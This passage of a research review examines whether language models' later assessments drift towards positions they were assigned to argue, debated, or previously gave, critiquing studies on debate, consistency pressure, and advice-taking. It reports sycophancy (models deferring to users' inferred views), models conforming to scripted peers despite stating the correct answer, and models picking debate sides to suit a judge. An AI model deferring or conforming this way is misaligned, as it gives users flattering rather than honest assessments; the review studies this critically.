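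Llama's results show why it helps to test both supporting and opposing arguments. When the argument came with the question, even an opposing argument raised Llama's average agreement, from −0.31 to 0.07. Part of the rise after supporting arguments may therefore have had nothing to do with their content.

Kaur describes the shifts as sycophantic, but the prompt introduced each text only as an argument for or against the claim, without attributing it to the user. In a further experiment with crowdsourced arguments that people had rated for quality, Kaur found that an argument's strength affected how often models shifted toward its side. Deference alone does not obviously explain this, because a weak argument can reveal the user's side as clearly as a strong one. The prompts also told the models to answer "no matter how controversial the topic is" and to state the "correct opinion", which may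 have produced firmer ratings than an ordinary question would.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found a similar pattern but reached the opposite conclusion. The experiment used 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, with 132 one-sentence arguments in total. All the arguments on a question supported the same viewpoint, so the results show movement towards that viewpoint, not leakage between two sides. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority response counted as its answer.

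One version of the prompt only listed the arguments. Another falsely told the model that it had already agreed with each one. The next table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of questions on which the model endorsed the viewpoint. The model had to answer some questions with "I agree" or "I disagree" and others with "yes" or "no".

| Model | "I agree": listed | "I agree": told it had assented | "Yes": listed | "Yes": told it had assented |
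|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 53 | 47 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 40 | 20 | 13 |

Every figure is positive, so the arguments worked with or without the false record. The record had no consistent effect. It moved three of the five models further towards "I agree" but lowered Mistral's figure by 40 points. On yes-or-no questions, it almost cancelled the arguments' effect on gpt-oss-120b, which gave neutral responses more often.

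Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a record of personal agreement works best when the question also asks for a personal answer. The evidence for this is weak for the direct questions in the table, where "I agree" answers rose by an average of 35 points with the record and 31 without it, a difference of about one question in 30. The evidence is stronger for prompts that stated the viewpoint and asked the model whether it agreed. On those prompts, models switched to agreeing on an average of 34% of questions with the record and 20% with the plain list, though Mistral again showed the opposite pattern.

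To check for sycophancy, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from a different question, and agreement generally fell. When Gemma was asked whether it agreed with a stated viewpoint, a record showing that it had agreed with relevant arguments raised its agreement by 47 points. Replacing those with arguments from another question in the same subject area removed 40 of those points, and using arguments from a different area removed 33. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments is mostly responsible for the shift.

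The swap rules out a general habit of agreeing after a run of agreement, but it is much less informative about deference. A user who lists five arguments against a policy probably opposes it, so replacing those arguments with five about a religious question removes both the relevant content and the clue to the user's opinion. To separate persuasion from deference, an experimenter has to keep the arguments fixed and change what the user appears to believe, which neither Kaur nor Cisneros-Velarde did.

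### What a request suggests about the user

Sycophantic carryover begins with a sensible inference. Suppose half of users support a congestion charge, and supporters are three times as likely as opponents to ask for an essay in its favour. Once a user makes that request, the probability that they support the charge is

3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.

These numbers are invented, but people probably do ask more often for essays they agree with. The model would be right to guess that this user supports the charge. It makes a mistake only if it then rates the charge more highly to match the user's view.

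Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, cite several studies in which models mirrored users' stated opinions. In carryover, the user has stated no opinion, so the model must first infer one from the task. Telling the model that a coin toss decided the side should block that inference, because the 75% then falls back to 50%.

In a small pilot, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o about a random assignment, and its ratings still followed the essay. Deference to the user's inferred opinion should have disappeared there, unless the model failed to account for what random assignment implied. Leakage also survived the disregard instruction. Together, these results make carryover unlikely as the main cause.

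The coin toss only removes the clue to the user's opinion. A more demanding test would have the user openly disagree with the essay. They might say, "I'm against the congestion charge, but my debating society has put me on the other side. Please write my speech." If the model later defers to the user, its rating of the charge should fall. If the text or its authorship is responsible, the rating should rise.

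### "Your previous answer"

Wang and Koch compared the labels more directly, but without essays. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer from 1 to 7. They then showed each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, labeled as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it now gave the planted position a higher probability than its original first choice.

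This isolates the label almost completely, since the planted position came with no supporting argument. Among the three older models, the commitment rates were:

| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

None of the three models committed more often to the user's position than to its own supposed answer. For GPT-4o, the model used in the Putin experiments, labelling a position as the model's own was about twice as effective as labelling it as the user's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Cummins and colleagues that models don't meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's. In all three models, the user's label was more effective than another AI's, as we would expect if models defer to users, but deference can't explain why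 the model's own label was the most effective in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The labels mattered much less in the five newer models. When the planted position was labeled as their own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 committed in 12% of cases, Phi-4 in 18%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, GPT-5.4-mini in 20% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. All five still committed more often when the answer was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another AI's, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

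Wang and Koch report that newer models also favoured their own answer over the user's, by as much as 28 points, though they don't say that all five did. No newer model had a gap above 27 points between its own label and another AI's, so the model with the 28-point gap must have given the user's position no more weight than another AI's. That model, at least, showed no sign of special deference to the user.

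The effect depended largely on the word "your" in the usual prompt, which began "Note that your previous answer was". Wang and Koch tested four models on 20 dilemmas, removing "Note that" and "your" separately and together. Across the four models, removing "your" clearly reduced commitment, while removing "Note that" did not. GPT-4o was an exception and seemed to need both. It committed in 81% of cases with the full wording, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four wordings.

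These figures probably overstate what authorship would add to the shift after an assigned essay. Wang and Koch presented the planted position as the model's own earlier answer, so it looked like a sincere judgement. A model with no memory of the earlier exchange could reasonably treat it as evidence of what it had concluded after considering the dilemma. An essay written on instruction offers no such evidence, because the user picked the side. A model might also read "Note that your previous answer was 6" as a hint to give 6 again.

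Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers either, and the labels may matter less where the facts constrain the answer. The label also seemed to affect whether a model adopted a position more than whether it kept that position. When Wang and Koch repeated the planted position alongside an argument for the model's original choice, GPT-4o kept the planted position in about 24% of the cases where it had adopted it, whichever label they used.

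The three-label experiment would pair each label with an actual essay. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) includes a useful part of this design. Each model writes a counter-claim to each of 12 health claims. The experimenters then credit the counter-claim to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous online comment to an international health authority. They also vary the quality of the supporting evidence, from a small pilot to a large randomised trial, and ask for the model's view again. The model writes all the text, so differences between sources can't come from it finding its own style more convincing. Adding "you wrote this" and "the user wrote this" as sources would extend the method to authorship and deference.

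### Has the model read about the experiment?

A fourth possible explanation is that GPT-4o recognised the setup. Induced compliance appears in introductory psychology textbooks, which are probably in the model's training data, so it might have produced the result that the textbooks report. Its ratings would then reflect what it had read about attitude change, and would be weak evidence of how it would respond after writing an ordinary essay for a user.

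*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark designed to detect this kind of dependence. It compares prompts that name a famous experiment with prompts that present the same task as routine, and the textbook version of each task with a version built from invented material. The five completed experiments cover conformity, anchoring, framing, sunk costs and favouritism towards one's own group. None of them tests induced compliance or involves assigned advocacy.

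In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of them go along with the group. Bose gave models a transcript in which five scripted participants answered wrongly. On the textbook task, gpt-oss-120b never conformed when the prompt did not mention Asch, but it conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. It sometimes stated the correct length and then followed the group anyway. On an equivalent task with strings of invented symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from 0% to 39%.

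Two Llama models barely responded to the name alone. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, the model conformed in 46% of trials on the textbook task and 4% on the invented one. This difference suggests it was recalling a particular experiment. Bose also offers a simpler explanation of the gpt-oss-120b result, that a phrase such as "conformity experiment" works as an instruction to conform. Anchoring, the influence of an initial number on later estimates, did not depend on the name in this way, so we can't assume that a label effect found in one experiment will occur in another.

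Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment, and Bose found close to zero conformity when the experiment was not named. But the prompts Lehr and colleagues used closely followed the textbook procedure, including the nominal choice and the supposedly unrelated second task. Bose did not test whether a model can recognise an experiment from such cues alone.

Recognition could plausibly explain the extra leakage that came with choice, since choice strengthens attitude change according to textbooks. It explains the rest less convincingly. Textbooks describe people who argue against their own views, and they predict little change after a direct order. But GPT-4o's ratings also moved in the direction of essays that agreed with its view and essays that it wrote under orders. The ratings shifted even when Cummins and colleagues supplied a finished essay, which left the model no induced compliance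 to imitate.

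## Do models that debate an assigned side move towards it or away from it?

GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the side argued in a one-sided essay, when the context window contained only that side's case. After a debate, the context window also contains the opponent's case. For example, a model that has argued for a congestion charge will have read arguments against one, so its later rating could move towards its assigned side or away from it.

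In the earlier invented example, a baseline rating of 40 rose by 10 points when the model read an essay in favour of the charge and by 15 when it wrote one. Suppose that arguments against the charge lower the rating by the same amounts and the effects add up. A model that argues for the charge against an opponent then ends at 40 + 15 − 10 = 45. If it argues the other side, it ends at 40 − 15 + 10 = 35. Leakage is the difference between these ratings, 10 points, compared with 30 if the model had only written essays.

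Both conditions contain one case for the charge and one against it, so most of the text's influence cancels out. The rest comes mainly from the model having written one of the two cases, which makes a debate between equally good debaters a useful test of the effect of authorship. A more persuasive opponent could reverse the result. If the opponent's arguments move the rating by 20 points instead of 10, the two averages become 35 and 45, so leakage is −10 and the model leans away from the side it argued.

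### Which side did the models defend?

Geng and colleagues had pairs of models from different families debate safety queries and moral dilemmas for ten rounds. The safety queries were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Language models wrote the dilemmas around moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, artists want to hold a loud performance in a public square without the permits for amplified sound, and the model must say whether the city should allow it. Each pair debated 30 queries and 30 dilemmas, three times each.

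Before and after the debate, the models chose between two opposing statements, rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and took or described an action that implied a position.

| Model | Changed its choice of statement | Average movement in agreement | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
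| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence of leakage than they appear, because the debate prompt did not assign sides. The prompt, given in the appendix, tells each model that the other agent "will start with an opposing view compared to yours" and invites it to argue "why your view is correct". Since Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the models disagreed, "your view" most naturally means the model's own first answer. The experiment therefore tests what happens after a model defends a position it already holds, which is only part of the sequence from assigned advocacy to sincere assessment.

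The models had two statements to choose from, so a model that changed its choice had to switch to the statement it had argued against. GPT-5 did this on more than half of the questions. Counting these switches cannot show whether a debate left a model more convinced of its own side. The agreement score would have been negative in that case, but all four averages were positive. On average, therefore, the models moved away from the side they had defended, whereas GPT-4o had moved towards the side of its essay.

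The two measures sometimes differ on how far a model moved. Claude changed its choice on a quarter of the questions. If its agreement had moved only on those, it would have had to move by about 77 points on each to produce an average of 19.1. Claude probably also softened its position on many other questions without switching. Half the material concerned whether to answer a risky request. Geng and colleagues say that in a related persuasion task, Claude often refused such requests and so tended to convince the other assistant that they might be harmful. Some of the movement may therefore reflect growing caution about a request and have little to do with moral opinions.

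### How much of the change came from the opponent?

Geng and colleagues report no control in which a model simply answers the debate questions twice, so random variation could explain changes that look like persuasion by the opponent. If a model picks one statement 85% of the time, two independent answers will differ in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of cases, which is about how often Claude and GPT-OSS-120B changed their answers. Selecting questions on which two models disagree makes the problem worse, because some of those disagreements will have come from an unusual first answer, which the model would probably change if asked again.

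The reading task offers weak evidence that some switching is noise. After reading progressive works such as Marx's *Capital*, Grok 4 changed its choice on 14% to 28% of the political questions, depending on the work, but its average agreement score moved by about a point at most. Such frequent switches with so little net movement in the ratings may not reflect much change of view.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the missing control on factual multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question separately. Where they disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer under three conditions:

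| What the model saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other copies | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

An experimenter who ran only the last condition might conclude that the discussion changed half of the answers, but over a third changed without any discussion. The control rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The wording of the instruction also affected how often answers changed. On a smaller set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

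We can't subtract 37 points from GPT-5's 54.7%, because no copy had an assigned side and a factual question differs from a moral dilemma. The opponent may still have caused most of the change in Geng and colleagues' debates, but we can't tell from their design how much it caused.

Their persuasion task offers a rough check on whether defending a view helps to preserve it. One model tried to change the other's mind using a set technique, such as supplying facts, appealing to values or encouraging empathy, whereas in the debate both models tried to persuade. If defending a view helped to preserve it, models should have switched views less often after debate. GPT-5 did, switching 54.7% of the time after debate and 61% to 73% of the time after persuasion, depending on which of the five techniques was used. But DeepSeek switched slightly more often after debate, Claude's debate rate fell within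 its range for persuasion, and GPT-OSS-120B's rate was almost the same in both tasks. The comparison is loose because the target of persuasion could also reply, but it gives little sign that defending a view reliably makes a model keep it.

Reading and web research involved no opponent, and they produced smaller changes:

| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
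| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The gap may not be due to the opponent, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The reading and research tasks used 51 political survey questions, which nobody had selected for disagreement, and the models read books and speeches that often had little to do with a given question. The research agents kept only short excerpts from the web, partly because of copyright restrictions. Geng and colleagues think these short excerpts explain the agents' smaller shifts.

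After reading, the models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the source. They moved further when the source was conservative, probably because the models began with mostly progressive answers. The prompt also asked for a summary of the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so the model had its own sympathetic restatement in the context window when it answered the questions.

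Geng and colleagues also replaced up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question with a placeholder, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift. So in a debate, an opponent's general slant might also move a model as much as any particular reason does, though this test covered only two models, six works and ten topics.

### Newer models that disagree but don't switch

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that more recent models changed their answers much less. In each debate, two or three models, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, first answered 50 survey questions on political and social issues. They then replied to one another in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone set by the prompt. Their last answer matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

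The tone strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed. They reported strong agreement with the other model in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, but in only 9.5% to 19% of hostile ones. An instruction could therefore make a model more combative without changing its answer to the survey question. This is weak evidence against leakage, because Qian assigned the tone of the argument and not the side.

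Several differences could explain why Geng and colleagues found so much more switching. Qian didn't restrict the debates to questions on which the models disagreed, so there was often less to argue about. The models also gave their updated position in the same output as their reply, with all the initial answers still in view. This measures a debater's position during the debate, whereas a sincere assessment would have to come after someone had told it to stop debating.

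The visible first answer may have mattered a good deal. *Silent Dissent* (2026) put models in front of peers who unanimously gave a different answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer, and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden or removed.

Qian also came close to testing a silent opponent in a separate probe of Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The models rated their own earlier statement after either another model's argument or neutral filler of the same length. When both models had been mildly disagreeing, support for the earlier statement was lower after an argument than after filler, especially in Qwen. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Its chosen survey option barely moved, so an experiment that recorded only that option would have missed the change.

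A model that switches sides may also have changed less than its new answer suggests. *Silent Dissent* examined the activations of models that had gone along with the majority and found that the models still represented the premise behind their original answer. Strengthening that internal signal restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model. GPT-5 may likewise change what it says more than what it represents when it adopts its opponent's position.

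### Arguing against a measured belief

An experiment on leakage needs a reliable baseline and models that argue both sides, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had both in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times. They treated each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145.

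Before some of the debates, a model chose which side to defend. When the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's prior belief, such as a vindictive person for a model that had put duty before revenge, all four models frequently switched to the side the judge would favour. They rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A model's choice of side in a debate is therefore poor evidence of what it would say sincerely, because it may be picking the side that is easier to win with.

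The debates themselves did assign sides. When both debaters spoke at the same time, every model argued both sides of each question, with three speeches of about 200 words. The prompt forbade them to concede or abandon their side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was the real judge and was told to be objective. Models won more often when they argued for their prior belief.

Carro and colleagues conclude that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but a simpler explanation is that the judge shared those beliefs. On average, the judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, even though different models took turns defending that side. Most models would also agree on the answer to many of the questions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. A debater defending cheating would be arguing against its own prior belief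 and, most likely, the judge's.

A second comparison supports this explanation. The researchers had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's prior belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the argument against the belief for its clarity, relevance and use of evidence. If models argued badly for positions they rejected, it should usually have preferred the argument for the belief. Models appear able to write a good case for either side, and appear to lose when the judge disagrees with the conclusion.

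A model can therefore fill its context window with strong arguments against its prior belief. Carro and colleagues don't report asking the original questions again after the debates, so it is unknown whether those arguments changed the model's belief. Repeating the original question at the end of each transcript would have measured leakage directly, on topics where the baseline was unusually stable. These topics might show less leakage than usual, however, because the researchers had removed questions whose answers could change with the wording.

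### Confidence in winning

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy motions with sides that the researchers assigned on a balanced schedule. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. There were 60 debates in each of four settings:

| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
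|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, told the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets on winning should add up to 100. By the end of a debate between two copies of the same model, they added up to about 150. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of victory.

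Models were already confident after the opening speech, when each had written its own case but hadn't seen its opponent's. At every later bet, a model had still seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, because it couldn't read the opponent's speech from the current round. But the relative imbalance shrank during the debate, from one speech against none to three against two, so confidence should have fallen if it only followed the balance of text in the context window.

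Prasad and Nguyen discuss several other possible causes, including a general overconfidence that post-training can strengthen. Their most informative result is that average confidence rose only from 67 to 70 when they prompted models to consider why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves would. This suggests that the models had been looking for reasons on one side only, which is also a plausible cause of leakage.

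However, a model can be confident of winning a debate without believing the side it was assigned. When arguing for a congestion charge, it could sensibly give itself an 80% chance of winning but give only a 30% chance that the charge is good, if it expected a weak opponent or a sympathetic judge. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, a panel of AI judges ruled for the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A model assigned to oppose a motion could therefore have bet 70 on itself while thinking that the motion was right.

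A model's view of the motion and its confidence in winning can also diverge over time. An opponent's argument might convince a model that the charge is a good idea but leave it sure that it had debated better. The prompts made this more likely by telling models that judges would score the quality of evidence, the logic and the direct replies to the other side. The earlier research on human debating competitions avoided this ambiguity by also asking about relevant facts. Prasad and Nguyen asked only about winning, so their study covers assigned advocacy but not models' sincere assessments.

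### Random sides and a silent opponent

None of these experiments shows whether a model that debates an assigned side moves towards it or away from it. One experiment could test this by combining methods that mostly exist already. Researchers would assign the side by coin flip, then collect a baseline rating from the model before the debate and a sincere rating after it. They would take the baseline in a separate conversation, because seeing it in the context window might influence the model's later rating.

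The debate itself would come in three versions:

| Version | What the context window holds | What leakage would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent opponent | The model's speeches, with neutral filler in place of replies | Its own speeches and its role |
| Live opponent | Both sides' speeches | The same, after the opponent's arguments |
| Observed debate | The same speeches, credited to two strangers | Differences between the speeches or in their order |

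Suppose that leakage was 20 points with a silent opponent and 8 with a live one. The live opponent's arguments would have reduced leakage by 12 points, but the model would still lean towards its assigned side. In the observed debate, the coin would decide which stranger's speeches replaced the model's own. If leakage there was close to zero, the 8 points in the live debate would have to come from taking part in the debate.

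Random assignment also solves most of the problem of unstable answers. A model whose answers vary between 40 and 60 will vary in the same way whichever side it is assigned, so the noise cancels in the difference between the two averages. The experiment would still need to balance who speaks first. When Carro and colleagues' debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, and a participating model might also give extra weight to whatever it read last.

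Speaking order can also influence the participants' own verdicts, more in some models than in others. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimates how strongly models in moral debates followed verdicts others had already given in the same round. Seeing such a verdict multiplied the odds of adopting it by about 9 for a GPT model and 5 for Gemini, but had almost no effect on Claude. An opponent that spoke just before the final rating could therefore reverse the direction of leakage in one model and leave it unchanged in another.

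Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to testing this. Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 running their models, and their transcripts already contain assigned sides, live opponents and identical debaters. The transcripts lack ratings of the motion before and after the debate.

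## How strongly do a model's own earlier answers bind its later ones?

An essay or a debate speech contains both a position and reasons for it, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a model's later rating. If a model has only answered "Yes" to a congestion charge, without giving reasons, and that answer changes what it says next, the change can't be due to an argument. Researchers have used bare answers like this, in the form of multiple-choice letters and yes-or-no verdicts, to measure the pressure on a model to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

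These experiments test only one part of the sequence from assigned advocacy to sincere assessment, the effect of an earlier answer on a later one. No experimenter assigns the model a position to argue or later asks it to set that exercise aside.

### The same question twice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then asked each question again and let the model change its answer. The transcript still contained the first answer in half of the conditions, while in the other half they had replaced it with "xx".

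The second message also mentioned an adviser, supposedly another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and either hid its answer or made it agree with or contradict Gemma's.

| Adviser's answer | Changed its mind, first answer visible | Changed its mind, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees | 0% | close to 0% |
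| Contradicts | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All conditions | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

The top row is the cleanest test because the second message contains no new information about the city. Gemma changed its answer about one time in eight when its first answer was hidden, which is the ordinary variation of a model answering twice. It never did so when the first answer was visible. The visible answer also raised the model's confidence in that option by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two letters, so the rise is more than a change in how the model words its certainty.

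The model might have copied the letter without processing the question again. To check, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own answer in only 8.8%, so it was evidently still processing the question. Even so, it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a task chosen for being easy.

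Another possibility is that text in the context window outweighs what the model learned in training. In a version with invented cities, the prompt listed every latitude, so both the first answer and the evidence were in the context window. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, similar to the earlier results.

The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that chance could explain. This fits Wang and Koch's finding that models stick more to a position labelled as their own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

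Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. If it answered 16.8, there was presumably some basis for that number. This inference gives the earlier answer too much weight, because the model can use the same knowledge again and the answer adds nothing to it.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

Gemma tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible, but it often switched when an adviser disagreed. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, it switched in 85% of cases. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule to see whether this much switching was reasonable.

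Suppose the model is 90% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The ideal observer's new confidence in B is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

It should therefore keep B, with somewhat less confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not in this situation unless its initial confidence was at least about 96%. An adviser who is right 50% of the time gives no information on a question with two options, but Gemma still switched in most cases when its confidence was below 77%.

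On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it would have moved the ideal observer's, while the ratio for supporting advice was only 1.1. When the first answer was visible, the ratio for contrary advice was still 2.0 after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing it. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But deference alone should also make a model overreact to agreement, which Gemma barely did.

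This asymmetry may help explain why models in the debates that Geng and colleagues ran moved away, on average, from the side they had defended, since an opponent's speech is contrary advice with reasons added. The asymmetry also suggests that leakage could be easy to undo in conversation, because a user who objects to the essay's conclusion might reverse the model's later view, largely regardless of the objection's merits. Kumaran and colleagues tested only short answers from a fictitious adviser with a stated accuracy, so both suggestions go beyond their data.

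### A run of verdicts

People often use language models to judge many items in one conversation, where ten rejections in a row might affect the eleventh verdict. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each model judged each item ten times in each condition.

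Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points. The shift was 13.5 points on items where a model had been very uncertain in the fresh conversation, compared with 4.1 points where it had given the same verdict every time. The shift was no larger after 50 earlier verdicts than after 5. The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Random variation probably accounts for few of these changes, because repeated verdicts in fresh conversations agreed about 97% of the time.

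It is surprisingly hard to tell which way the verdicts moved. Temkit describes the overall shift as one towards "no". But the formula in the preprint scores each history by how much more often the model gives a particular answer, which is "no" after mostly negative or balanced histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. A negative score after a run of "no" verdicts therefore means that "no" became less common. The two readings give very different results:

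| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Following the formula | Following the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 | "Yes" up 11 points | "No" up 11 points |
| Balanced | −10.1 | "Yes" up 10 points | "No" up 10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 | "Yes" up 5 points | "Yes" up 5 points |

The nearest equivalent to leakage is the gap in "yes" verdicts between the mostly positive and mostly negative histories. This gap is about 17 points in the direction of the earlier verdicts according to the description, but about 6 points in the opposite direction according to the formula.

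Follow-up tests on two of the models favour the formula. In a fresh conversation, the probability that the first word of the verdict on code would be "Yes" was only 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose in both models after either kind of one-sided history. On the same code, balanced histories produced scores of −30 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and −45 for Llama. Because both models rarely said "yes" to begin with, they had little room to move that far towards "no", so the histories must have made them more lenient.

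Leniency after a string of rejections looks like a contrast effect. Temkit wrote correct earlier verdicts into the transcript, so a run of "no" verdicts on code came with badly flawed programs. Next to those, a borderline program may look acceptable. The experiment can't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the items judged, and it has no condition that attributes the verdicts to someone else. Replacing the verdicts with unrelated trivia questions produced much smaller shifts on code (5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 for Llama), so the length of the conversation is not the main cause.

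The lack of growth between 5 and 50 verdicts is also weaker evidence about consistency than it first appears. Balanced histories had almost as much effect as negative ones, so a shift can appear without any consistent run for the model to continue. Temkit also put five "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced history of 50, and found scores of −36 to −39 points in every case. But fully balanced histories averaged about the same in those two models, so the five extra "no" verdicts may have added nothing. In Llama, the probability of "Yes" did rise between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after negative histories and 13 points after positive ones. No test used fewer than five turns, so the effect of a single verdict is unknown.

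### One word's effect on a different question

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolates the effect of a single answer more precisely. The November preprint covers 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. In each conversation, Armstrong asked the model two questions about the same thing, supplied the first answer, and let the model give the second. The supplied answer was "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other. The two conversations were otherwise identical until the model answered the second question, so any difference in its answer came from that one word.

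The comparison uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities in which equal steps represent equal amounts of evidence. If p is the probability of "Yes" and the only alternative is "No", the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives zero, higher probabilities give positive numbers and lower ones give negative numbers. Armstrong calls the effect of the first answer on the second the coupling:

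coupling = (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "Yes" to question 1) − (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "No" to question 1).

One of Armstrong's pairs is "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Suppose the model says "Yes" to the hobby question 60% of the time after calling chess a sport and 80% of the time after denying it (these numbers are invented). The log-odds of "Yes" are 0.41 and 1.39, so the coupling is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. It is negative because a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second less likely, which is sensible here since people tend to contrast sports with hobbies.

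Coupling and leakage both compare two conversations that differ only in something the experimenter chose, which is a supplied answer for coupling and an assigned side for leakage. In 21 of the models, the first answer moved the probability of "Yes" to the second question up or down by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In the remaining model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points.

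Log-odds may also explain why Temkit found the largest shifts on uncertain items. Lowering the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 50% down to 27%, but takes 95% down only to 87%. The same change in log-odds therefore moves an uncertain verdict about three times as far as a confident one, which is close to the ratio between Temkit's two figures. The conversation may influence both kinds of item equally, even though the probabilities shift more for uncertain ones.

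### The trace an answer leaves

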